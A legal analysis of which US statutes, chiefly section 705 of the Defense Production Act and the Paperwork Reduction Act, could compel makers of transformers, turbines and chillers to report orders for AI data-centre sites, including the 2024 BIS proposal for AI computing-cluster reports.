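# Legal Authorities for Requiring Heavy Electrical Equipment Suppliers to Report AI-Related Orders

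## What suppliers would report, and the legal means of compelling a report

Large AI models are trained and run in data centres that can draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Before it can operate, such a site needs heavy electrical equipment: large power transformers, which step the grid's high voltage down to a level the site can use; switchgear, which routes current and cuts it off in a fault; chillers or other cooling plant, which remove the servers' heat; and often gas turbines, which generate power on or near the site. The makers' order books therefore hold a partial record of where large AI sites are being built, and a government could try to require the makers to hand it over. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law written for this purpose. Whether an existing law would work depends on details such as who owns the factory and whether the goods cross a border.

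An AI-related order is one for heavy electrical equipment destined for a site that will train or run AI models at large scale. The supplier knows the buyer, the delivery location, the equipment's rating, and the order and delivery dates. The rating matters most for judging a site's size because it gives a rough ceiling on the power the equipment can supply, although sites also buy spare capacity. The buyer of record may be a utility or a construction contractor, in which case the contract may not name the AI company.

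By July 2026, the American turbine maker GE Vernova had a backlog and reservations for 116 gigawatts of gas turbines and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. Arkolith's *GE Vernova's 116 GW Backlog Tests AI Power Demand* reports that the company's data-centre orders passed $5 billion in the first half of the year. With waits this long, an order can reveal a site years before the site draws any power. But customers often reserve a production slot before signing a firm order, and they may do so before choosing a site. In the second quarter, they converted 10 gigawatts of reservations into firm orders, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). Requiring suppliers to report reservations would therefore give an agency earlier notice than requiring them to report only firm orders, but some of the entries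 would have no address.

### Four legal instruments

A subpoena orders a named person to produce documents or to testify. Many US agencies can issue one without first going to a judge, and an old report by the U.S. Department of Justice counted about 335 such powers across the executive branch. Only a court can enforce a subpoena, so if a supplier refuses to comply, the agency has to litigate. Subpoenas suit an investigator who already has a particular supplier or site in mind. A subpoena collects existing records, so an agency that wants next quarter's orders will ordinarily have to issue another.

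A one-off survey requires many firms to answer the same questions. The main American example is the industrial base survey run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls. BIS issues these surveys under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry and national defense. In a 2025 notice, BIS estimated that 28,000 respondents would spend 8 to 14 hours each on them. Firms that received BIS's older *S2T2 survey* had 30 calendar days to answer, and the agency committed to publishing their answers only in aggregate. A survey can cover a whole industry, but its results start to go out of date as soon as they arrive.

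A standing reporting rule removes that weakness by requiring suppliers to report every qualifying order, either as it occurs or at fixed intervals, without a new request. This is the instrument that would give a government a current view of all AI-related orders. It also needs the broadest statutory authority, because the duty continues indefinitely and applies to firms that nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

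The remaining option is to attach a reporting requirement to a licence. A government that can forbid a transaction can usually also permit it on conditions, which may include providing information in the application or reporting afterwards. Firms generally comply, because one that refuses to report risks losing the permission it needs. However, the requirement does not cover suppliers whose sales need no licence.

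### Five questions to put to any statute

A statute may authorize a subpoena but not a standing reporting rule, or it may cover only exporters. Five questions help distinguish these statutes.

1. Whom does the statute bind? Some powers extend to any person, others only to exporters, power companies or firms under foreign control. A duty on data-centre operators does nothing to make a transformer manufacturer report.
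2. What triggers it? An agency may need a declared emergency, a suspected offence, a shipment abroad or equipment above a certain size before it can ask anything.
3. Does it reach domestic sales, meaning sales in which the goods are made and delivered within one country or within the EU customs territory? Much trade law applies only to exports, a term with its own legal definition.
4. Can the duty be continuing? A power to obtain information "when needed" may justify one questionnaire, or several, and still fall short of a permanent rule.
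5. How may the government use the data? A statute may restrict publication, sharing between agencies, or use against the firm that reported. A statistical office that can publish national totals may have no right to tell a security agency about one site in Ohio.

### OMB clearance

A US agency with a suitable statute usually also needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office. The Paperwork Reduction Act, which Congress passed in 1980 and rewrote in 1995, requires federal agencies to obtain this approval before they put the same questions to ten or more persons. An approved form carries an OMB control number. The detailed rules, in the eCFR's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), cover both voluntary and compulsory questions. They bind only US federal agencies, so they do not apply to a request from a European authority.

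The market for large gas turbines is concentrated enough that a reporting request might reach fewer than ten persons. Jaffe (2026) reviews the backlogs of the major manufacturers and gives figures for three: GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi. An agency that required reports from those three by rule would probably still need clearance, because OMB deems any reporting requirement in a rule of general applicability to involve ten or more persons, however few firms it affects in practice. It is less clear whether a questionnaire would need clearance. OMB presumes that a request to all or most of an industry meets the threshold, but the agency could try to show that the true number is smaller. It would have to count everyone it addressed within any 12-month period. Turbine makers also have many separately incorporated subsidiaries and affiliates, and the agency would have to count any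 to which the recipients could be expected to pass the questions.

Investigations of specific parties are exempt from clearance once the agency has opened a case file on that party. An agency can therefore subpoena one turbine maker in an open case without clearance, but it needs clearance for a general inquiry into turbine makers. Intelligence activities and certain compulsory demands in antitrust cases are also exempt. Congress has sometimes lifted the requirement for a particular collection of information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024).

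The ordinary procedure has two rounds of public comment. The agency publishes a notice and takes comments for 60 days. It then sends the proposal to OMB and publishes a second notice, which opens another 30 days of comment. OMB has 60 days to decide, and if it misses that deadline, the agency can demand a control number good for up to one year. Otherwise approval lasts at most three years, so the agency must seek renewal even if the reporting rule is permanent. When the reporting duty is part of a proposed regulation, the agency can combine the first round with the comment period on the regulation.

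To win approval, an agency has to show that its questions are the least burdensome way of getting what it needs, that it cannot already get the information elsewhere, and that it will use the answers. It must also have procedures to protect trade secrets, which order books certainly contain. By default, OMB will not approve reports more often than quarterly, or a deadline of less than 30 days for a written response, unless the agency proves that a statute or some other substantial need calls for it. GE Vernova's customers ordered 52 heavy-duty turbines and 61 aeroderivative ones (smaller machines based on jet engines) in the second quarter of 2026, by Turbomachinery Magazine's count. Requiring the company to report each order as it came in would far exceed the quarterly limit. A quarterly list of orders would comply, and it would be only slightly less timely, given how long the equipment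 takes to arrive.

To use the emergency procedure, the agency must certify that the information is essential to its mission and is needed before the normal time limits expire. It must also show why it cannot follow the normal procedure, for instance because delay would probably cause public harm or because something unforeseen has happened. An emergency control number lasts no more than 90 days.

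The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US Department of Energy's statistical agency, sought emergency clearance in 2024 for a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners, who, like AI companies, run large, power-hungry computing facilities. OMB approved the survey on January 26. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the survey in court, noted that ordinary clearance "normally takes several months". On February 22 a Texas trade association and the mining company Riot Platforms sued, partly on the grounds that the emergency request and approval violated the Paperwork Reduction Act, according to the settlement posted by the law firm Orrick (2024). The next day a federal court issued a temporary restraining order that barred EIA from requiring the plaintiffs or their members to respond and told it to sequester any answers it already had. Three days later OMB withdrew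 the emergency collection, according to Baker McKenzie's *To end a lawsuit department of energy agrees to halt its survey* (2024). The parties then settled, so no court made a final decision on whether the emergency was real. Equipment suppliers could make a better argument against an emergency request than the miners did, because if a turbine ordered today arrives in 2031, a few months of public comment would hardly defeat the purpose of asking about it.

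EIA has moved more slowly with data centres. In March 2026 it launched three voluntary pilot studies, for which EIA (2026) had identified 196 companies. It told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that it planned to follow them with a mandatory survey after notice and comment. On November 27 it proposed an annual survey of every US data centre with a computing capacity of at least 1 megawatt, some 1,400 respondents. Comments run until January 26, 2027, and the form has no control number yet, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The notice does not specify whether answering will be compulsory. The survey would ask data centres about their energy use in the previous year, while supplier reports would cover equipment for sites that do not yet exist, so an agency would have a fair answer if OMB objected that the two collections overlap.

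An agency that skips clearance may be unable to penalize suppliers that don't report. Under 44 U.S.C. 3512 (govinfo, *Public Printing and Documents*), "no person shall be subject to any penalty" for failing to comply with a covered request that lacks a valid control number. The same protection applies if the agency fails to tell recipients that they need not answer a request without one. A supplier can raise this as a complete defence at any time, before the agency or in court. OMB's definition of "penalty" includes fines and the denial or suspension of a licence. If an agency requires an uncleared report as proof that a firm qualifies for a licence, it must let the firm prove this in another reasonable way.

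This defence looks strong in the statute but has rarely succeeded in court. *Paperwork Reduction Act*, by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, finds that attempts to use it have failed "almost without exception". The only two successes it identifies, both in the Ninth Circuit, involved people who mined on Forest Service land without filing a plan of operations. One reason is that section 3512 gives no protection where a statute itself imposes the duty to report, as several appeals courts have said in tax cases. A supplier that ignored an uncleared questionnaire would probably have a stronger case than those taxpayers, because a statute that merely lets an agency ask questions leaves the agency to create the duty. Even so, the cryptocurrency miners' tactic looks like the greater threat to a reporting scheme. They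 went to court before facing a penalty and stopped the collection within a day.

### Six sample orders

Each of the six orders below is for equipment at a site that will train or run AI models at large scale. The orders are invented but ordinary. GE Vernova, for example, is adding turbine capacity in South Carolina and France, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*.

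| Order | Equipment | Place of manufacture | Site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large power transformers | United States, at a US-owned firm | Ohio |
| B | Large power transformers | United States, at a plant with a foreign parent | Ohio |
| C | Large power transformers | South Korea | Texas |
| D | Gas turbines | South Carolina | Malaysia |
| E | Chillers | Italy | Spain |
| F | Gas turbines | Germany | United Arab Emirates |

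Orders A and B are both domestic sales and differ only in who owns the factory, so any difference in their legal treatment comes from the foreign parent. Order E is also a domestic sale, because the chillers cross a national border but stay within the EU customs territory. Order D is an export from the United States, and order F is an export from the EU. Order C supplies an American site from a factory outside the United States, so a US agency may have to get its report from an importer or a local subsidiary.

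## The information power in the US Defense Production Act

Order A is a domestic sale by an American-owned transformer maker, so neither export law nor foreign-investment law lets a government ask about it. The existing statute most likely to cover it is the Defense Production Act (DPA), specifically section 705. Congress passed the Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, and modelled it on statutes that had let the President direct industry during the Second World War. Four of its seven titles lapsed in 1953 (Neenan and Nicastro 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). The other three remain: Title I lets the President move chosen orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue, Title III pays for new industrial capacity, and Title VII contains the general provisions, including section 705.

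### What section 705 authorizes

Section 705 of the U.S. Congress's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), as since amended, authorizes the President to obtain information from "any person", which the Act defines to include individuals, companies, associations, and state and local governments. The definition has no exception for foreign firms or for firms without defense contracts. It also covers buyers, so an agency could question a city-owned utility that ordered a transformer as well as the factory building it.

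The President may, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, make people keep records, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. A rule requiring suppliers to report their orders every quarter would fit this wording, which BIS relied on in 2024 when it proposed regular reports on AI computing clusters. A supplier that sells through a construction contractor may never write down where the equipment ends up, but a rule could require it to keep a record of the delivery site. It is less clear that a rule could make the supplier find out who will run the computers there.

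The main limit is that the information must be "necessary or appropriate", in the President's discretion, to enforcing or administering the DPA itself. The power also extends to industry studies of whether the US industrial base can support the national defense. An agency would therefore have to connect its questions to something the Act does, and a general wish to know where AI companies are building would not be enough.

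Title I may justify a reporting requirement better than an industry study, which is the usual basis. Section 101(c) lets the President prioritize orders for equipment to maximize domestic energy supplies if he finds the equipment scarce, critical and essential for purposes such as building energy facilities. Priority ratings apply to individual orders, and an agency needs to know what orders exist before it can change their sequence, so this purpose would justify asking for the buyer, rating and delivery date of each order. Section 102 might justify similar questions. Once the President has designated a material as scarce, it forbids people to accumulate more of it than their business reasonably demands, and the Act defines "materials" broadly enough to include finished products. Either argument would look weak in court if the government had no real plan to issue a rating or designate a material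 as scarce.

Congress requires the President to issue regulations that set two preconditions for each inquiry. A competent official must define its scope and purpose before it starts, and no "Federal or other responsible agency" may already have adequate and authoritative data. The second condition looks easy to meet for AI-related orders today, since even EIA's proposed data-centre survey would not cover them.

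If a recipient defies a subpoena, the government can seek an order from the federal district court where the recipient lives, is found or does business. Disobeying that order is contempt of court. Section 706 also lets a court order compliance with any provision of the Act without requiring the government to post a bond. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a large equipment maker, but its executives would probably take the prison term and the contempt power more seriously.

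Section 705(d) bars the government from publishing or disclosing a supplier's information if the supplier asks for confidential treatment or the President deems the information confidential. The President can lift this bar by determining that withholding the information is contrary to the interest of the national defense. Anyone who willfully breaks the rule faces the same penalties as a supplier that refuses to answer. A supplier can therefore expect its order book to stay hidden from competitors. But the rule restricts only publication and disclosure, so an agency could still use the answers internally, for example to decide which orders deserve priority. It is uncertain whether passing a supplier's answers to another department counts as disclosure. If it does, the President could permit it by making the same national-defense determination.

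Section 707 also gives suppliers some protection from their own customers. Nobody is liable for damages or penalties for complying with a rule, regulation or order under the Act, even if a court later finds it invalid. An AI company would therefore have trouble suing its turbine supplier for breaking a non-disclosure agreement by filing a compulsory report.

### Does "national defense" cover a transformer?

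The Act defines national defense as "programs for military and energy production or construction", homeland security, stockpiling, space, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, and "any directly related activity". The definition also includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating impact on national security, including economic security and public health.

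Gas turbines fit this definition easily because they produce energy. Transformers and switchgear fit almost as well because they are part of energy construction, and a utility that loses a large transformer may be unable to restore service without a replacement. Chillers are the hardest of the four to justify because they consume electricity. An agency would have to argue that the data centres they cool are critical infrastructure, or that orders from data centres leave too little cooling equipment for military and other defense needs.

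The definition does not mention AI models. The government could argue that it covers them because they have military uses, or because large data centres are critical infrastructure. The President could also designate AI as a "critical technology", a term that includes any technology he designates as essential to the national defense. These are serious arguments, but each adds a step that a court could reject. A survey of equipment makers avoids that step as long as its questions are about equipment. An agency could ask how much of a factory's output goes to data centres and how much longer utilities wait as a result, because both questions concern the supply of transformers. Asking which company will train a model in a particular building is a question about AI, even if the agency puts it to a transformer maker. The delivery address is a less clear case. An agency might need it to judge which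 regions face shortages, although the state alone would often be enough.

A supplier might also object that the definition refers to "programs" and one company's private purchase is not a program. The agency could answer that it is studying how much supply private purchases leave for the programs. That is a good justification for requesting totals, but a weaker one for requesting details about any one site.

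Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidize favoured industries. Neenan and Nicastro also describe a gradual expansion, but they attribute it to amendments by Congress. The criticism is therefore weaker for transformers and turbines than it would be for AI models, because Congress included energy and critical infrastructure in the definition.

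### The 2026 determination on transformers

In 2026 the President determined that transformers are essential to the national defense, as President Biden had done for transformers and other grid components in 2022. Both were decisions under Title III, which lets the government make loans, guarantee private ones, commit to purchases and install equipment in private factories. The current administration has used DPA money widely in the energy sector. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest recipient was a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

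The determination does not require transformer makers to report anything, and an agency can send a survey under section 705 without a presidential finding about the product. The determination helps indirectly in two ways. First, a supplier would struggle to argue that transformers have nothing to do with national defense after the President had formally found otherwise. Second, if the government finances new transformer factories, knowing who is buying the existing output is plausibly "appropriate" to administering that program. Neither point applies to chillers just because the same customer orders both.

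The President also changed the DPA delegations to the Energy and Interior departments in 2026. Delegation matters because an agency can use section 705 only to support functions it holds. Executive Order 13603, the main delegation since 2012, gave the Energy Department the Title I powers over energy and left the Commerce Department with most manufactured goods. A new power to finance energy projects would give a department a reason to want suppliers' order data, but not a survey procedure, because the existing rules apply only to BIS. The department would need its own regulations that met the two preconditions, or it could ask BIS to run the survey. BIS does work with other departments in this way. In November it announced a survey with the Department of War of about 500 manufacturing entities on additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America.

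### Surveying the transformer makers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's procedure is in 15 CFR Part 702, which the bureau posts alongside its current surveys. For large power transformers, the procedure would work roughly as follows.

1. BIS confirms its authority. Part 702 rests on the DPA and Executive Order 13603, so BIS would not need a new order from the President.
2. Staff define the scope and purpose. They might ask whether American and foreign factories can supply the grid and military bases while demand from data centres grows. They also check for duplication, although Part 702 asks only whether adequate data are already available to BIS, which is a little narrower than the statute's wording.
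3. BIS obtains OMB clearance and prints the control number on the survey's cover page.
4. It sends each recipient a letter that explains the survey and sets a deadline. Under Part 702 the recipients can be suppliers or customers of the industry, so BIS could write to utilities, contractors and data-centre developers as well as factories.
5. The recipients answer the questions as asked. BIS's own guidance gives the example of a question about which customers order "widget A", and the correct response is a list of those customers. For transformers, BIS could ask for every order above a certain rating, with the buyer, delivery location, dates and intended use.
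6. An official of the firm certifies that the answers are complete and correct. BIS may grant more time, generally no more than two weeks, but the original deadline stands until it does.
7. BIS returns incomplete answers for correction. If a firm still does not comply, BIS may issue a subpoena and the government may go to court to enforce it. Prosecution for willful refusal is also possible.

Two of the rules would matter a great deal to a government that wants information about particular sites. A firm that supplies only totals when BIS has asked for specifics has not complied, and a private non-disclosure agreement does not excuse a firm from answering, because the statutory duty overrides it. Without these rules, many suppliers could satisfy the request by giving a regional total and citing their customers' privacy.

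BIS treats every survey response as confidential, whether or not the firm asks. Only the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, can decide that the national defense requires disclosure. This makes a survey a poor way to inform the public about AI construction. It could still inform the government if the Under Secretary made that decision, or if sharing within the government did not require it.

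Part 702 defines a survey as a request that supports an assessment of an industry and the resulting study, so it is an awkward basis for a permanent reporting duty. BIS could repeat the survey every year, checking each time that nobody else has the data. To get reports on every order as it arrived, BIS would do better to write a new regulation under section 705, which expressly mentions regulations and reports. It would then have to explain why administering the DPA requires continuous monitoring of the market. A working system of priority ratings for transformers would be a good explanation, whereas an interest in AI alone would be a poor one.

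### Orders A, B and C

Order A is straightforward because the manufacturer and its records are in the United States, where a federal district court can enforce a subpoena against the manufacturer. This holds even though the sale is domestic. If the manufacturer does not know who will use the site, BIS can also survey the buyer.

In order B, the American company that runs the foreign-owned factory is a "person", like the manufacturer in order A, and foreign ownership does not reduce its duty to report its own orders. The company could argue that its factory falls outside the purpose of the survey, but this argument should fail. It would rely on the Act's definition of the "domestic industrial base", which is framed in terms of domestic sources. A domestic source has to do substantially all its research, engineering and production for certain government contracts in the United States or Canada,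 so a plant that builds to designs from a foreign head office might not qualify. But section 705 refers to the "United States industrial base", which the Act does not define, and its power extends to any person. A study of American capacity would also be of little use if it left out foreign-owned factories in America.

The parent's own records are harder to reach. Head office may have negotiated the sale to a global AI company and may hold the only document that names the site. BIS has three ways to try to get it:

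- It can ask the American subsidiary. US courts generally make a company produce documents that it controls, which can include papers that it has a right to obtain from a parent. A subsidiary that needs the sales contract to build the transformer is likely to have such a right. It is much less likely to have one over the parent's correspondence about other projects.
- It can ask the parent directly. If the parent does business in the United States itself, a district court may be able to enforce the request. If it has no physical presence there "of any kind", Part 702 allows BIS to exempt it. BIS does not have to grant the exemption, but refusing it would achieve little unless a court had jurisdiction over the parent.
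- It can ask the customer, who will usually have its own copy of the contract. For a site in Ohio this is likely to be the quickest way.

Section 705(b) lets a firm keep its original records where they are if, by the deadline, it supplies sworn copies or agrees with the government on what the records contain. A parent company in Germany or Japan could therefore comply without shipping the originals. It could still object that its own country's law forbids the disclosure, and a US court would have to weigh that objection.

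Order C is for transformers from a factory in South Korea. If the Korean manufacturer has a sales subsidiary in the United States, BIS can survey the subsidiary about its American orders. If it has none, BIS probably cannot survey the manufacturer, but it can still ask the importer and the Texas buyer about the transformers. Both would have to answer, because Part 702's exemption for unconnected firms does not cover anyone who distributes, uses or procures the products in question. The statutory purpose is slightly harder to satisfy, because a Korean factory is not part of the US industrial base. But to assess whether American factories could meet defense needs, BIS needs to know how much the country imports. One of the Act's findings is that the United States must respond to events abroad that could reduce its supplies of critical materials, including energy.

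Section 705 applies regardless of where the goods go, so the same survey would also cover order D if it included gas turbines. The manufacturer in South Carolina would have to report its Malaysian sale if BIS asked for all orders.

### How Commerce has used these powers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) interprets section 705 as extending beyond weapons. Its current survey on pharmaceutical ingredients goes to recipients that deal in civilian goods, and BIS requires them to answer under section 705 and Part 702. On the page where it posts the rules, BIS also promises that individual answers will not affect a firm's eligibility for government funding, and that it will treat forecasts as speculative and use them only for aggregate, statistical purposes. If BIS made the same promise about forecasts to equipment makers, it would lose some of its earliest information about AI sites. A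 reservation for a turbine in 2031 is arguably a forecast, so BIS could not use it to find a site.

The transformer industry has its own precedent, but it rests mainly on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. In May 2020 the Commerce Department opened a section 232 inquiry into imports of transformers and the steel cores used in them. Section 705 could at most have been a tool for collecting the inquiry's data. The inquiry supports the view that transformers are a national-security matter, but it is weak evidence that BIS can demand customer-level orders for another purpose. The DPA does generally require the government to treat a component as critical if a section 232 petition has led the President to determine that it is.

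The closest precedent for asking about customers is a questionnaire that the Commerce Department sent to chipmakers in September 2021, during the chip shortage. It asked about their inventories, backlogs and the largest customers for their products. Responding was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the department would turn to compulsory measures if companies did not cooperate. Many answered by the November deadline. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, said its response contained no customer-specific data, and the department did not then require any.

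The threat of compulsion produced much information about the industry but less about individual buyers. A request for AI-related orders would meet the same resistance, because the government would want the buyer's identity and location. Under a Part 702 survey, BIS could reject an answer like TSMC's as inadequate. But the 2021 episode did not test whether a court would uphold a BIS demand for a foreign company's customer list.

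### Expiry on December 11, 2026

Most of the DPA, including section 705, is due to expire on December 11, 2026. Section 2004 of a stopgap spending law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, set this date by replacing September 30 with December 11 in section 717(a) of the DPA (Congressional Record, 2026). The House accepted the Senate's version of the bill, H.R. 6500, on September 1 by 370 votes to 48 (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*), and the President signed it the next day (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). Congress had still not agreed on full-year spending by November 23 (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026), so any further extension would most likely come in another stopgap.

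The Act has lapsed several times. Neenan and Nicastro count 53 reauthorizations by 2023, often for short periods. Congress let the Act expire in October 1990 and did not renew it until the following August, when it backdated the renewal to cover the gap. The latest lapse began on September 30, 2025, when Congress also failed to fund the government, and continued into November. Congress then set a new expiry date of September 30, 2026, which the current stopgap replaced.

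The effect of a lapse on section 705 is unclear. Section 717(a) ends all of Title VII except sections 707, 708 and 721, which would end section 705 too. Yet section 705 gives the President the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". BIS could argue that those words would be pointless if the power ended with the rest of the title. A supplier could reply that Congress listed the provisions it wanted to survive and left this one out. The two-year clause probably preserves some of the power, because a court will try to give effect to both provisions. But the information must still serve the enforcement or administration of the Act, so the clause is a reasonable basis for finishing an investigation into an old violation but a weak one for starting a new study of transformers.

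A 1975 law keeps the priority power over energy equipment in section 101(c) in effect even if the rest of the DPA expires. An agency could therefore argue that it would still have that power to administer after December 11, and that it could use section 705 to do so for two years. The argument has some merit, but an agency would be unwise to base a reporting system on it.

The Act's expiry date already affects ordinary surveys. If BIS wrote to transformer makers in early December and gave them 30 days to respond, their deadline would fall after the Act expired. Section 706 preserves lawsuits over violations that occurred before an authority ended, but a firm that has not answered before its deadline has not committed a violation. BIS would have to rely on the two-year clause or wait for Congress to renew the Act. Even a backdated renewal might not allow prosecution of a firm that ignored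 the survey during the gap, because the Constitution forbids punishing conduct that was not a crime when it happened.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 7688, would replace this run of short extensions with a five-year one, moving the expiry date to September 30, 2031. Warren Davidson, a Republican, introduced it in February with supporters from both parties, and the House Financial Services Committee reported an amended version on April 15. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

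The bill would renumber section 705 as section 305 and raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, both for refusing to answer and for leaking confidential answers. It would also bar the President from using the power to obtain sensitive personal information, meaning identifying details whose disclosure could cause substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness to an individual. This restriction would hardly affect reporting on suppliers' orders, which mostly identify companies and sites, though BIS might have to leave out some details about individual employees or private buyers.

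A smaller edit in H.R. 7688 could matter more. Section 705 now covers information that is "necessary or appropriate", in the President's discretion, and the bill would delete "or appropriate" and the reference to discretion. For industry studies, the President could obtain only information "essential" to perform them. BIS could still ask transformer makers about capacity, backlogs and the share of orders from data centres, because any serious study would need that information. It would be harder to justify asking for the exact address of each AI site. A permanent duty to report each order would be harder still to justify, because the agency would have to show that a periodic survey was not good enough.

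The bill would also send every civil challenge to an action under the DPA to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit. Miners stopped EIA's cryptocurrency survey by suing in a trial court in Texas, and the change would help an agency facing a similar suit. Equipment makers could still seek an emergency order, but only from the D.C. Circuit.

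## The 2024 proposal to use that Act for reports on AI computing clusters

In 2024 BIS proposed using section 705 to create a standing duty to report large AI models and the computing clusters that train them. The proposal never took effect, and it would have applied to the owners of the computers rather than their suppliers. It is still the closest precedent for a duty to report AI-related orders.

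### From executive order to draft rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose AI models that could pose a serious risk to security. These companies had to report on their training activities, safety tests and protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The section also told the Secretary to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A government might hope to learn similar information from a transformer maker's order book, but under the order it would come directly from the cluster's owner.

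On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. BIS later called this survey a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). On September 11, it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have added a permanent reporting duty to Part 702, its survey regulations.

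The proposal covered US citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and entities organized under US law, including their foreign branches. A foreign company's American subsidiary would therefore have had to report, but a company organized abroad would not, even if it built a US cluster in its own name.

Two activities would have triggered a report:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations, which measures the total arithmetic that goes into a model;
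- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster running at that peak would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to complete a reportable training run. Real clusters run below their peak, so they would take longer.

Each quarter, a covered firm would have told BIS about any such activity it had carried out in the past quarter or planned for the next six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would have covered plans up to October 15. BIS would then have sent questions for the firm to answer within 30 calendar days. It could also have demanded corrections within 14 days and clarifications within seven. A firm with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

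The draft was less precise about clusters than about models. The topics that BIS's questions had to cover all concerned models or national security risks in general. None covered a cluster's location, which the order required firms to report, though BIS could add questions. The order also covered anyone who possessed a cluster, while the draft covered those "coming into possession" of one, so it was unclear whether a firm had to keep reporting a cluster it already had. SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, asked BIS to clarify this.

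BIS estimated that at most 15 companies met the thresholds and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. SIIA calculated that this is about 333 hours per company, while BIS expects an ordinary survey response to take 8 to 14 hours. Even so, BIS planned to use its existing OMB clearance for industrial base surveys instead of seeking a new one.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. BIS does not appear to have finalized the rule or formally withdrawn it. The revocation removed the instruction to collect these reports, but section 705 and the 2012 order that delegates its authority to the Commerce Department remain in place, so BIS could propose a similar rule. It would have to justify the thresholds and questions itself, because most of them came from the revoked order.

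### The objections

No court has ruled on the arguments below. Nobody had sued over section 4.2 when the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organization, examined it in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* in 2024, and the revocation then left little to challenge in court.

Critics complained most often that the DPA exists to get goods made and that Biden was using it to oversee AI developers. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, gives the fullest version of this argument. She accepts that section 705 is broadly worded but points out that information collected under it must help administer the Act. She argues that the Act is about supplying tangible goods for defense, that AI was not in short supply, and that the order rested on general worries about fraud, bias and lost jobs. That criticism fits the order's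 statement of purpose better than it fits BIS's draft. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software increasingly depend on AI models. It said it needed to know how many companies had the hardware to develop advanced models so that the government could decide whether to stimulate development.

LawAI called the production objection "legally dubious", and that seems right for computing clusters. Section 705 expressly covers studies of industrial capability, and counting the country's large clusters is one way to measure it. The objection is stronger against BIS's questions about safety tests. BIS answered that the armed forces need reliable models, but by that reasoning it could ask about the quality of almost any product the military might buy.

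Other critics doubted that AI had much to do with national defense. *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, by the National Taxpayers Union (NTU), found an "incredibly limited provable nexus" between the two and questioned whether the hacking and weapons risks were feasible. Later evidence has since weakened the doubt about hacking. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had found that Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability.

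Ball and Frazier nevertheless read the information power narrowly. They describe Title VII, which contains section 705, as a "potpourri" of provisions meant to help administer the Act rather than to grant expansive powers. They think an inquiry should look for weak points in supply chains that could affect the country's readiness for war or a similar emergency. They were writing about a plan to make AI companies submit models for government vetting before release, which would demand much more than reporting that a cluster exists. But their reading would also cast doubt on the 2024 rule, because BIS was interested in how models behaved as well as in whether the armed forces could obtain them. The text of section 705 weakens their argument, because it does not mention supply chains and includes industry studies as only one example of what it authorizes.

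Section 705 does not require a national emergency, contrary to the claim that the President needed one. Another provision of the Act, which Mehra quotes, lets the President act to meet defense requirements "during peacetime" as well as in emergencies. H.R. 7688 would add an emergency condition elsewhere in the Act, letting the President use the Title I priority power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The proposal to add this condition suggests that the Act does not already contain it.

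The most serious of these objections is that the duty has no end date. LawAI noted that earlier surveys had each covered an industry at a single time, and that BIS had last assessed the AI sector in 1994. It considered a duty to report on an "ongoing basis" unusual. BIS replied that AI was advancing so quickly that the government needed an "ongoing assessment" to base its decisions on current information. The words "by regulation" in section 705 give BIS some support, because regulations normally continue until an agency repeals them. But BIS justified the rule as an industry study, and a study ordinarily ends. A court could accept that section 705 allows standing duties in general and still ask why this study needed quarterly reports. BIS would have had a better answer if it had set an end date or promised to publish a periodic assessment based on the reports.

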